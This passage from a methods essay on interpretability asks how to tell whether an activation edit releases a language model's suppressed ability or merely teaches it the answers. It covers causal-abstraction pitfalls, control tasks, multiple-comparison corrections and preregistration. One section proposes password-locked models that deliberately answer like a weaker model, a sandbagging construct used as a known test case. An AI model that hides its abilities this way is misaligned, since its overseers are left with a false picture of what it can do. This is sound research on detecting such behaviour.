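The same problem affects nonlinear edits. Suppose one moves three activations by (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, −2). The changes seem to depend on the activation, but each raises 2x + y by 2. Their average, (1, 0), does too, so adding that one vector to every activation would work just as well.

This suggests a low-compute test for any successful nonlinear edit. The experimenter records the changes the edit makes on the training prompts, averages them, and adds the average as a fixed vector on new prompts. If this works as well as the edit itself, the edit has only found a better linear direction. If it fails, the experimenter can then train an affine map to reproduce the recorded changes. These changes give the linear control a clearer target than the original objective did, so it is less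 likely to fail only because of poor training.

### How strongly each observation discriminates

The table covers three simple cases: one better fixed vector is enough, one site is enough but the edit must be nonlinear, or several layers must change together.

| Observation | Better fixed vector | Nonlinear edit at one site | Edits at several layers | How well it discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
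| Result of a one-layer transplant on the test prompts | Success | Success | Failure | Strongly for the number of layers, not at all for linearity |
| Well-trained linear and nonlinear edits at one site, on new kinds of prompt | They tie | The nonlinear edit wins | Both fall short | Strongly |
| Average change from a successful nonlinear edit, added as a fixed vector | Success | Failure | No clear prediction | Strongly if it succeeds; if it fails, an affine edit may still work |
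| Best pair of edits against the best single-site edit | They tie | They tie if the single-site edit is nonlinear | The pair wins | Strongly, if tuning is equal |
| Neither edit changes a continuous score alone, but both together do | Possible at a later site | Possible | Expected with redundancy | Moderately |
| One dose helps some prompts and hurts others | Unlikely | Expected in some cases | Possible | Moderately against a fixed vector, weakly against an affine edit |
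| Fewer side effects at the same release rate | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weakly |
| Smaller edit for the same effect | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weakly |
| Plateau, threshold or reversal in the dose curve | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weakly |
| Joint gain in percentage points above the sum of the separate gains | Possible | Possible | Possible | Very weakly |
| Low cosine between two successful vectors | Possible | Possible | Possible | Hardly at all |

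## Can an intervention succeed without finding the suppressed ability?

A nonlinear edit can beat every matched linear control on new prompts without releasing any suppressed ability, because the edit itself may be computing the answers. In the extreme case, the edit ignores the original activation. If the right answer to every test prompt is "Paris", an affine edit with A = 0 and b equal to an activation that leads to "Paris" gets a perfect score in any model that can write the word.

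Even when the correct answer varies between prompts, an edit can succeed by computing the answer itself from information in the activation. Suppose an activation contains three numbers, x₁, x₂ and z, where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 and the model's answer is the sign of z. The task is to give the sign of x₁ × x₂, but the model never multiplies them. An edit that multiplies x₁ by x₂ and replaces z with the product makes every answer correct, including on new prompts.

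An edit releases an ability if the model does the computation that produces the answer and the edit only lets it take effect. If the edit does part of that computation, it teaches the ability instead. A full transplant has a safeguard against teaching, because it copies activations that the model itself computed. A fixed vector has a weaker safeguard. It is the same for every prompt, so it cannot contain answers that vary between prompts, but it can still push the model towards a particular answer. A flexible trained map has neither safeguard.

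### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a flexible map can achieve in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, changes that variable, and makes the corresponding change in the network. If the outputs agree for all such changes, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

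In one of their tasks, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm's intermediate variable records whether the giver was mentioned first or second, and the algorithm then outputs the other name. Changing the variable should therefore change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

To make this change in the network, the researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. The researcher applies φ to the activations from the original sentence and a second sentence, copies the variable's coordinates from the second into the first, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Training adjusts φ to make the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's, and the score is the percentage of held-out swaps where they match. Release methods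 based on invertible maps use the same kind of function, so they face the same problem.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
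- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The theorem depends mainly on its second and third conditions. Each activation identifies its input, so φ can act as an enormous lookup table. The table can always contain an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires, because every output is reachable. The theorem does not establish that training would find such a map, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. Its last condition excludes networks that cannot do the task, so the evidence about those networks comes from experiments.

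### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The first experiments used a small network that receives four groups of numbers. It must decide whether comparing the first group with the second gives the same result as comparing the third with the fourth. Guessing would be right about half the time. Before training, when the network's weights were random, the most flexible map still reached over 80% in the best of five runs.

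Sutter and colleagues then used the mango task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. A nonlinear map reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100% from the start. An untrained model has not yet learned the task, so these scores cannot come from releasing a suppressed ability.

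The score for linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the largest model's own performance and approached 100% only late in training. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but without the linear restriction there is no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

### Stricter tests and stricter maps

The perfect scores came from held-out sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model it still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names. A test that held out sentences but not names would not have revealed this.

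This is a good reply to the claim that nonlinear maps are uninformative, but it covers one task and one model size. It also depends on choosing the right thing to hold out. In the multiplication example, the edit works for any combination of x₁ and x₂, so new prompts would not expose it.

Another reply is to restrict the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of permitted operations as part of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. According to the paper, there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, so a linear restriction would have excluded no confirmed case at the time. But researchers who mostly use linear tools are unlikely to confirm a nonlinear one.

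Linear maps can be restricted further. To compare circuits in different networks, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. Without such a limit, a linear map could turn a difference of 0.001 that doesn't affect the network into a change of 1 that does.

### A linear edit through an inactive pathway

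Linear edits can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0.

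Suppose the input is 1 and we want the network to behave as if it were 5. The activations for these inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying only the third number from the second set into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Copying only the first number gives (5, 0, 1), and copying only the second changes nothing, so the output remains 1 in both cases.

We now copy only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length 1. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the edit adds (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit uses the difference in the first number to change the second, although the network normally uses neither number to produce its answer.

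Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like those in the mango task. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer, where at least three-quarters of the dimensions don't affect the next matrix's output. Copying the component along this direction reduced the correct name's lead over the repeated name by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect that output. Copying the whole hidden activation slightly increased the lead.

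A direction trained in the residual stream did much better. It reduced the lead by 140.7%, which put the repeated name ahead on average, and by 127.5% once its ignored part was removed. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider this direction faithful to the model's computation and argue that residual-stream edits are less prone to the illusion.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test would also reject the direction that carries the signal in the copying network. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

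This objection depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1, while the formula for copying along a direction assumes a length of exactly 1. Wu and colleagues suggest that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic shows that it disappears.

| Direction | Output with the whole direction | Ignored part removed | Ignored part removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
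| (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version of the test separates the two directions in this example. Without rescaling, the direction that carries the signal looks slightly worse than the other. The example therefore explains how the illusion could arise but is a poor demonstration of how to detect it. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden coordinates can make the two directions swap roles.

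Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the preferred name's lead over the other name can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so three such shifts together could change the answer. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where single directions changed the answer in 74.8% and about 70% of cases.

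Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to make the model return one known answer. This is close to the "Paris" edit, and the remedy is to fit a direction on many facts and test it on others.

They still disagree about whether a normally inactive pathway is an illusion or a property of the network. For release, what passes through the pathway matters more. In the copying network, the edit transfers a value that the network computed from the input 5. The experimenter would be wrong about where the network keeps that value, but the edit has not taught the network to copy.

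### A linear edit that adds a rule

A linear edit can also connect two features that the model never connected. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine an English language model with an extra neuron that encodes whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. No later layer uses this neuron. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

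Suppose the neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" then gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1). Replacing the first activation's component along (1, 1) with the second's adds (3, 3) to the first activation. The result is (0, 2), so the model continues "The man" with a plural verb. The edit has made the verb depend on gender, which it doesn't in the unedited model.

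Such false features appeared in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when the experiments used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. The verb direction is active in ordinary use, unlike the inactive direction in the copying network, so checking for normally inactive directions would not expose the problem.

### Repeating the search where there is nothing to release

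The untrained Pythia models suggest a general control, which is to run the same search, with the same data and tuning, on a model known to lack the ability. If the resulting edit works about as well in that model, success in the original model is no evidence that the intervention released a suppressed ability.

An obvious comparison for Xun's task is the version of the model trained only on observational records, which was rarely correct. But its low score does not prove that it lacks the ability, since the ability may be suppressed there too. An untrained copy avoids that doubt, but it differs from the original in many other ways.

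An edit's failure in the comparison model can also mislead. The two smallest Pythia models never learned the mango task, but the nonlinear map scored lower in them after full training than before any training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training made the information in the models' activations harder to access. An edit may therefore fail because the comparison model's activations are hard to use, even if the same edit would teach the task to another model. The best comparison is a model with the same architecture and as much of the same training as possible, except for whatever produced the ability.

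### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control that uses the same model but gives the probe a different task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure for parts of speech. The researcher assigns each word a random label and uses that label wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, so the difference between its accuracy on real and random labels, called selectivity, estimates how much of its success comes from something other than memorisation.

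To adapt this to release, an experimenter could assign each name or object a random target answer, fit the edit to those answers, and test it on new prompts containing the same names or objects. If the edit scores 90% with the real answers and 85% with the random ones, it can write almost any answer into the model, so the 90% is weak evidence of release. Each name or object must keep the same random answer across prompts. Otherwise no edit could predict the held-out answers, and even a very flexible edit would appear to pass.

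Researchers disagree about how to interpret these controls. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on real parts of speech. The paper gives other evidence that the method was selective, and questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for the random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create an unnatural task. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, which rewards memorisation. Low selectivity therefore does not prove that the edit taught the answers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it leaves the cause of success unclear.

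One random assignment is also too few, because it can't show how much control scores vary. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares directions with two controls, one using random labels and the other random directions, and finds that the controls differ more in spread than in average. If both controls average 0.50, a real result of 0.70 is four standard deviations above average when the control scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, but only one when they have a standard deviation of 0.20.

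### Unrelated facts

Facts allow a cleaner test, because learning one fact does not reveal an unrelated one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this to study unlearning, or training meant to remove information from a model. They retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. For information from the models' original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the retraining could not have supplied the tested facts, the models must still have contained much of that information.

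Deeb and Roger changed the models' weights, but the same split would work for an edit to activations. The experimenter fits the edit on some suppressed facts and tests it on unrelated ones. If only the facts used for fitting return, the edit has probably stored them. If the unrelated facts return too, that is strong evidence of release, provided the test questions cannot be answered by guessing or from their format.

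The test is much weaker for skills, because an edit that learns a skill from some examples can apply it to others. The edit that replaced z with x₁x₂, for example, can multiply new numbers too. An edit that learned to estimate causal effects in some of Xun's worlds might likewise succeed in new ones without using the suppressed ability.

### Models with a known answer

Experimenters can build a test case with a known suppressed ability. For example, they can train one model to solve a type of puzzle only when the prompt contains a password, and to answer like a weaker model otherwise. They train a second model similarly, except that it answers like the weaker model with or without the password. They then use the same search on both models to fit an edit on prompts without the password. Equal improvement in both models would be evidence against the edit having worked by releasing a suppressed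 ability.

The password also shows how the model answers when nothing suppresses the ability, including its mistakes. An edit that releases the ability should tend to reproduce those mistakes. If it gives correct answers where the model fails even with the password, the edit is probably supplying some of the ability itself. Sutter and colleagues similarly found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, and they suggest that even these maps may partly learn the task.

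They also ran an experiment with a known answer, though it tested how networks compute a result, not whether they suppress it. They trained small networks on a logic problem that two algorithms can solve, forcing each network to store the intermediate results of one algorithm. With linear maps, the built-in algorithm scored about 100%, while the alternative scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100%, so the scores no longer identified the one they had built in.

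An intervention that releases an artificially hidden ability may not work in natural cases. A short round of training might hide an ability through a simple mechanism, while a behaviour like the one Xun studied may depend on many parts of the model. Deeb and Roger similarly caution that unlearning can appear more robust when researchers test it on information added in later training than when they test it on information from the original training.

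### Limits on capacity

Limiting the size of an edit is only a partial safeguard against it storing answers, because even one vector has considerable room. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits, while a list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers needs at most 1,000 bits. This doesn't show that adding the vector could retrieve all those answers, but the vector's size alone can't rule it out.

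How much an edit can memorise also depends on the amount of training data. In the comparison task, Sutter and colleagues tried to match the network to an algorithm that stores its entire first group of numbers. With 1,000 training examples, the nonlinear map scored over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million, the same kind of map scored no higher than 55% on its training data. Readers therefore need both the number of parameters and the number of training examples to judge how much an edit could have memorised.

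Description length counts the bits needed to specify the edit plus the bits needed to correct its remaining errors. Suppose the task has 10,000 random yes-or-no answers, which take 10,000 bits to list. An edit that takes 2,000 bits to specify and leaves 1,000 bits of corrections captures a pattern, because the total is only 3,000 bits. An edit that takes 9,500 bits and leaves 500 bits of corrections totals 10,000 bits, so it saves nothing over listing the answers.

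However, a short description does not prove that an edit releases an existing ability. The rule that replaces z with x₁x₂ is very short, but it teaches multiplication. An edit with a long description may still release an ability, since a model might store that ability in a form that takes a complicated map to reach. Any fixed limit on description length will therefore admit some edits that teach and reject some that release.

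Comparing how large a map different models require is more informative. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored 100% almost from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, so training had made the algorithm easier to match. If an edit works with a small map in the original model but needs a much larger one in a copy without the ability, the original is probably doing some of the computation. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but acknowledge that they cannot justify it formally.

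## How easily would a wide search produce a false success?

Comparison models and unrelated facts help an experimenter tell whether an edit taught the model its answers. They don't rule out an edit succeeding by luck, which becomes likely when someone tries many edits. Xun therefore recommends testing nonlinear and multi-site methods under preregistered criteria, calling the space of possible release mechanisms "large and forgiving".

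### Counting the variants

A modest search in Xun's small transformer might cover its 8 layers, 2 classes of token position (observational records and everything else), 6 families of intervention, 5 doses and 3 random starting points for training the edit. That makes

8 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 1,440

variants, all of them at a single layer. Allowing any combination of layers raises the 8 to 255 and the total to 45,900. Choices made after the runs count too. Four measures of success and three ways of selecting worlds would turn the original 1,440 variants into 17,280 chances of a positive result.

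A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If no variant works and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in n tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 tests. With 1,440 tests, the experimenter should expect about 72 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.000035 for 1,440 tests. Suppose the experimenter uses a one-sided paired sign test, which counts only the worlds where the edit changed the answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the edit is useless, each change is equally likely to be in either direction, so the chance that all n changes are from wrong to right is 1/2ⁿ.

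| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Fewest changes that can pass, all in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.0036 | 9 |
| 1,440 | 0.000035 | 15 |
| 17,280 | 0.0000029 | 19 |

With 1,440 tests, the minimum rises from 15 changes to 20 if one change is in the wrong direction. Xun's ungated test produced two changes at full dose, one in each direction.

### Correlated variants

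The results of real variants are correlated. In Xun's first scan, transplants at the observation positions gave nearly the same release rate in layers 0 to 3, so testing all four layers adds few new chances of a lucky result. If the five doses always succeeded or failed together, the 1,440 variants would amount to only 288 separate tests. The Bonferroni correction is still valid for correlated tests, but it is stricter than necessary.

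A permutation test takes the correlation into account. For each world, the experimenter records how much better each variant of the edit did than a control edit. If the two are equally good, this difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The experimenter flips the signs for a random selection of worlds, using the same selection for every variant, and records the highest average among all 1,440 variants. Repeating this thousands of times shows how high the best average tends to be by chance. The best variant's actual average should beat 95% of these chance results. The test needs no further model runs.

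### Why the winner looks better than it is

A measured release rate is the true rate plus some error, and picking the highest of many measurements favours variants whose errors happen to be positive. If 1,440 independent variants all have the same true rate, the highest measurement will typically be about 3.3 standard errors above it.

The small samples in *Evidence-Type Competition* show how large this bias could be. The confidence interval for the eight selected components, from −0.43 to 0.67, implies a standard error of about 0.28. With errors of that size, the best of 1,440 useless variants would show a release rate of about 0.9. Three randomly chosen attention heads in layer 3 produced a rate of about 0.4 in absolute value, twice the 0.20 for the selected components.

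Picking the variant with the highest measured rate also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the variants' true release rates are normally distributed with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and measurement adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. True differences then account for 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or a fifth, of the variance in the measurements, so a variant measured at m has an expected true rate of 0.10 + 0.2(m − 0.10). The highest measurement among 1,440 variants would be about 0.84, but that variant's expected true rate would be only about 0.25.

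### The noise floor

Part of the error comes from the questions themselves, because the intervention records they provide are noisy. For *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun simulated a perfect interpolator, which fits the best straight line to the four records provided for each question. Even the interpolator gets the sign of the effect wrong in 26% of cases. Averaging its answers over two, four or eight draws of the records reduces the error rate to 17%, 12% or 9% respectively.

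This noise can make a useless edit look like a release. Suppose an experimenter selects worlds where the model gave the wrong sign, applies the edit and draws new records. If every world has the same 26% error rate and the draws are independent, an edit that does nothing will appear to correct about 74% of the selected worlds. If five worlds were selected, the chance that it appears to correct all of them is 0.74⁵, or 22%. The real figure would be lower because errors tend to recur in harder worlds. Using the same records before and after the edit avoids the problem.

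Xun allowed for the noise floor by comparing the number of reversals with a 9% error rate instead of with zero. By that standard, 19 reversals in 50 worlds are far more than chance would produce (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸), while 4 are about the number expected. In the first 10 worlds, suppression also seemed stronger where the observational correlation was stronger, but the relationship was not significant across 50 worlds (p = 0.14).

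The minimum error rate is higher in the CLadder worlds, where Xun estimates that a perfect reader would get the sign wrong 19% to 45% of the time. At those rates, it would misread about 5 to 12 of the 27 negative worlds, so even an intervention that fully released the suppressed behaviour could leave many sign errors.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some brain regions seemed to respond, because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with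 positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they do not expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

Correcting for multiple tests is not enough when the baseline is too easy to beat. The researchers also trained linear probes to detect sentiment in 1,000 sentences, using the real BERT and 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed the copies. In Pythia-160M, however, probes for the locations of named places did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on randomised ones.

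Their test ranks the real result among the random ones. If k of B random networks do at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 1,440 variants would take 28,799 random networks. An experimenter can instead run the whole search on each random network and compare only the best results. This is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough for the 5% level, but searching all of them takes 28,800 additional runs.

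### Random features and rival explanations

Two studies found similar problems with sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite activations as combinations of features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders for Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders for randomised copies of those models. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had another language model explain each one, then use the explanation to judge which words had activated the feature. In many settings, features from trained and random transformers scored about equally well. A control that replaced each input word's vector with fresh noise scored near chance.

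Heap and colleagues found that, in later layers, features from trained models responded to a wider range of words, while features from random models usually responded to one word or a few. They do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. A random network can preserve some of the structure of its input text, and an autoencoder may describe that structure correctly. Earlier studies of chess models and one-layer transformers did find clear differences between trained and random networks, so the problem depends on the model and the measure.

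*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. The partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). On causal editing, the measure closest to releasing a suppressed behaviour, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found the model's own features. The result does not show that random features are as good as learned ones, because the rest of each autoencoder was still trained, and one version allowed its feature directions to move up to 37° from their random starting points.

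They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, one of the four types recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

More data will not always identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic tasks, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that several algorithms could match the same network.

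*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two different circuits explain the same outputs. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce every output, and they are equally simple. Their failures appear only when someone intervenes on a component. For example, setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the circuit with only B cannot predict. Two searches for a way to release a suppressed behaviour could likewise find different edits that both replicate, without either identifying the whole mechanism.

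*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as limits on probe capacity and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to the proposal that all these failures be addressed by developing better methods instead of adding statistical tests.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is to hold out a final test set. The experimenter tries all 1,440 variants on one group of worlds and tests only the winner on another. Because this is a single test, five changes in the right direction can be enough instead of 15. This requires more data. Only 7.9% of the worlds in Xun's localisation test were eligible, so getting 50 new eligible worlds would require generating about 630. The test set can also be used only once, because an experimenter who adjusts the edit after seeing the result is using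 the set for selection.

When data are scarce, nested validation lets the experimenter use every world for both searching and testing, in different rounds. The experimenter divides the worlds into five parts, runs the whole search on four and tests the winner on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. If the search also uses five-part validation to choose its winner, this takes 5 × 5 × 1,440 = 36,000 fits. Each round may choose a different edit, so the result measures how well the search procedure works rather than how well any single edit works.

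Correcting for every variant requires no extra data but makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose an edit changes 20 answers, each with an 80% chance of going the right way. To pass a single test, at least 15 must go the right way, which happens 80% of the time. With the Bonferroni threshold for 1,440 variants, at least 19 must, which happens only 7% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results, so it suits a first screening, where a few false leads are acceptable.

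Reporting every variant takes little effort if the experimenter logs them automatically. Doing so lets readers see whether a success came from 3 attempts or 1,440, although it does not correct the p-values.

Testing an edit on new worlds cannot show whether it depends on the quirks of one trained network. Checking that requires training a new model and refitting the edit to it, which takes little compute at 25.7 million parameters but may be impractical for a large language model.

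Preregistration limits the number of tests before any are run. It takes planning time and commits the experimenter to choices that may turn out to be poor. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan first and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Psychologists adopted both practices after many published findings in their field failed to replicate.

### Xun's protocol

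Xun recorded MD5 hashes of the study's criteria, prewritten claims, stopping rule, code and settings before running the experiments they applied to. An MD5 hash is a 32-character string computed from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different string.

These commitments ruled out several ways of rescuing the result. Xun could not change the gate's threshold after seeing that the gate never opened, judge success by the regression slope instead of the intercept, treat the tiny differences between the per-instance and fixed directions as meaningful, or run the follow-up anyway.

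Xun also kept exploration and confirmation separate when choosing the site. A pilot compared five sites on 11 measurable worlds, and the chosen site, the observation positions in layers 2 and 3, had a release rate of 0.785. In the confirmatory test on 48 worlds, its rate was 0.889. Another site had a higher pilot rate, 0.829, so Xun had not simply picked the top scorer, whose rate would usually fall on retesting.

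Fixing a criterion in advance does not make it a good one, and the intercept threshold may have been impossible to meet. Xun had also committed to the wording of the claims before seeing the data, but one claim declared the whole family of linear directions inadequate, which the experiment was too narrow to show.

The protocol also did not stop Xun from misreading the silent gate at first. The prewritten claim for that test was only that the method had not achieved release, which was true whether the direction had failed or the pipeline had never added it. The error was visible because the log contained both the original reading and the correction.

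Outsiders can check only part of this. Xun describes the log and hashes as released, so a reader can compare the files with their hashes and recompute the results. But a hash does not show when it was created. The preprint prints no hash values for the criteria and mentions no timestamp from an independent service, so readers have to trust Xun about the order of events. *Evidence-Type Competition* prints three hashes, but these identify versions of the code and don't show when a plan was written. MD5 is also a poor choice because someone can prepare two different files with the same MD5 hash. Posting a newer hash, such as SHA-256, to a public registry before the experiment would solve both problems with little effort.

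### Exploration and confirmation

Strict preregistration can slow exploration, because a researcher who has to register every idea will try fewer of them, and nobody knows yet which nonlinear or multi-site edits are worth testing. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which argues for stricter statistical standards, exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

The usual reply is to use separate data for exploration and for the final test. Researchers can try anything on the exploration data, provided they log it, and register only the few candidates they take to the final test. They can also keep exploring after a preregistered failure if they label the results as exploratory. For example, testing doses above 1 in Xun's model would have been a reasonable exploratory step. Separate data are harder to get when examples of the behaviour are rare, but Xun's worlds come from a generator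 that can produce more.

### A specimen plan

The following plan would test one nonlinear candidate and one multi-site candidate in Xun's model, using the kind of world where transplants have already worked.

| Item | Choice fixed before the final test |
|---|---|
| Worlds | 360 eligible worlds: 240 for fitting the edits, 60 for choosing settings and 60 for the final test |
| Nonlinear candidate | An affine map plus a small neural network, at the observation positions in layer 3 |
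| Its control | An affine map alone, with the same positions, data, training objective and tuning effort |
| Multi-site candidate | Affine maps in layers 2 and 4, trained together |
| Its control | The best affine map at any single layer, with equal tuning effort |
| Main measure | The distance between the slope of the edited answers and the slope with zeroed observational records |
| Criteria for success | The candidate is closer than its control in at least 39 of 60 worlds, and its release rate is at least 0.10 higher |
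| Limit on damage | No more than 2 of 40 familiar worlds change from correct to incorrect |
| Reasons to stop early | In the 60 worlds for choosing settings, a transplant in layer 3 restores less than 0.8, or a control already restores more than 0.9 |

The release rate here is the total gain across worlds divided by the total gap. Ties and unreadable answers count against the candidate. There are two comparisons, so each has a significance threshold of 0.025. A candidate that is no better than its control would be closer in 39 or more worlds about 1.4% of the time. One that is truly closer in 70% of worlds would reach 39 about 84% of the time.

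The second early stopping rule matters because Xun scored the linear directions on the CLadder worlds. The directions may work much better here, which would leave the candidates little to improve on.

To check whether an edit teaches the answers, the experimenter trains another model on the same kinds of prompt but with intervention records from unrelated worlds, so training does not reward using them. If the same fitting procedure brings this model's answers about as close to the targets, success in the original model does not count as release.

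The experimenter posts a SHA-256 hash of the plan to a public registry, then opens the final test set once. If the nonlinear candidate succeeds, the prewritten claim is that this edit released more of the behaviour than this affine map did, at this layer and in this kind of world. If it fails, the prewritten claim is that the test found no advantage of the required size, which is weaker than saying that linear edits are enough. The multi-site candidate has claims of the same form, but is less likely to succeed because a transplant at one layer already restores most of the behaviour in these worlds.

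The experimenter would need to generate about 4,560 worlds to find 360 eligible ones. Xun's localisation test used 3.82 GPU-hours for 608 worlds, so this step would take roughly 29 GPU-hours if GPU time grows in proportion to the number of worlds. The experimenter then repeats the fitting and the final test on a second model trained from another random start, and claims that the result holds beyond one network only if the final test succeeds on both models.
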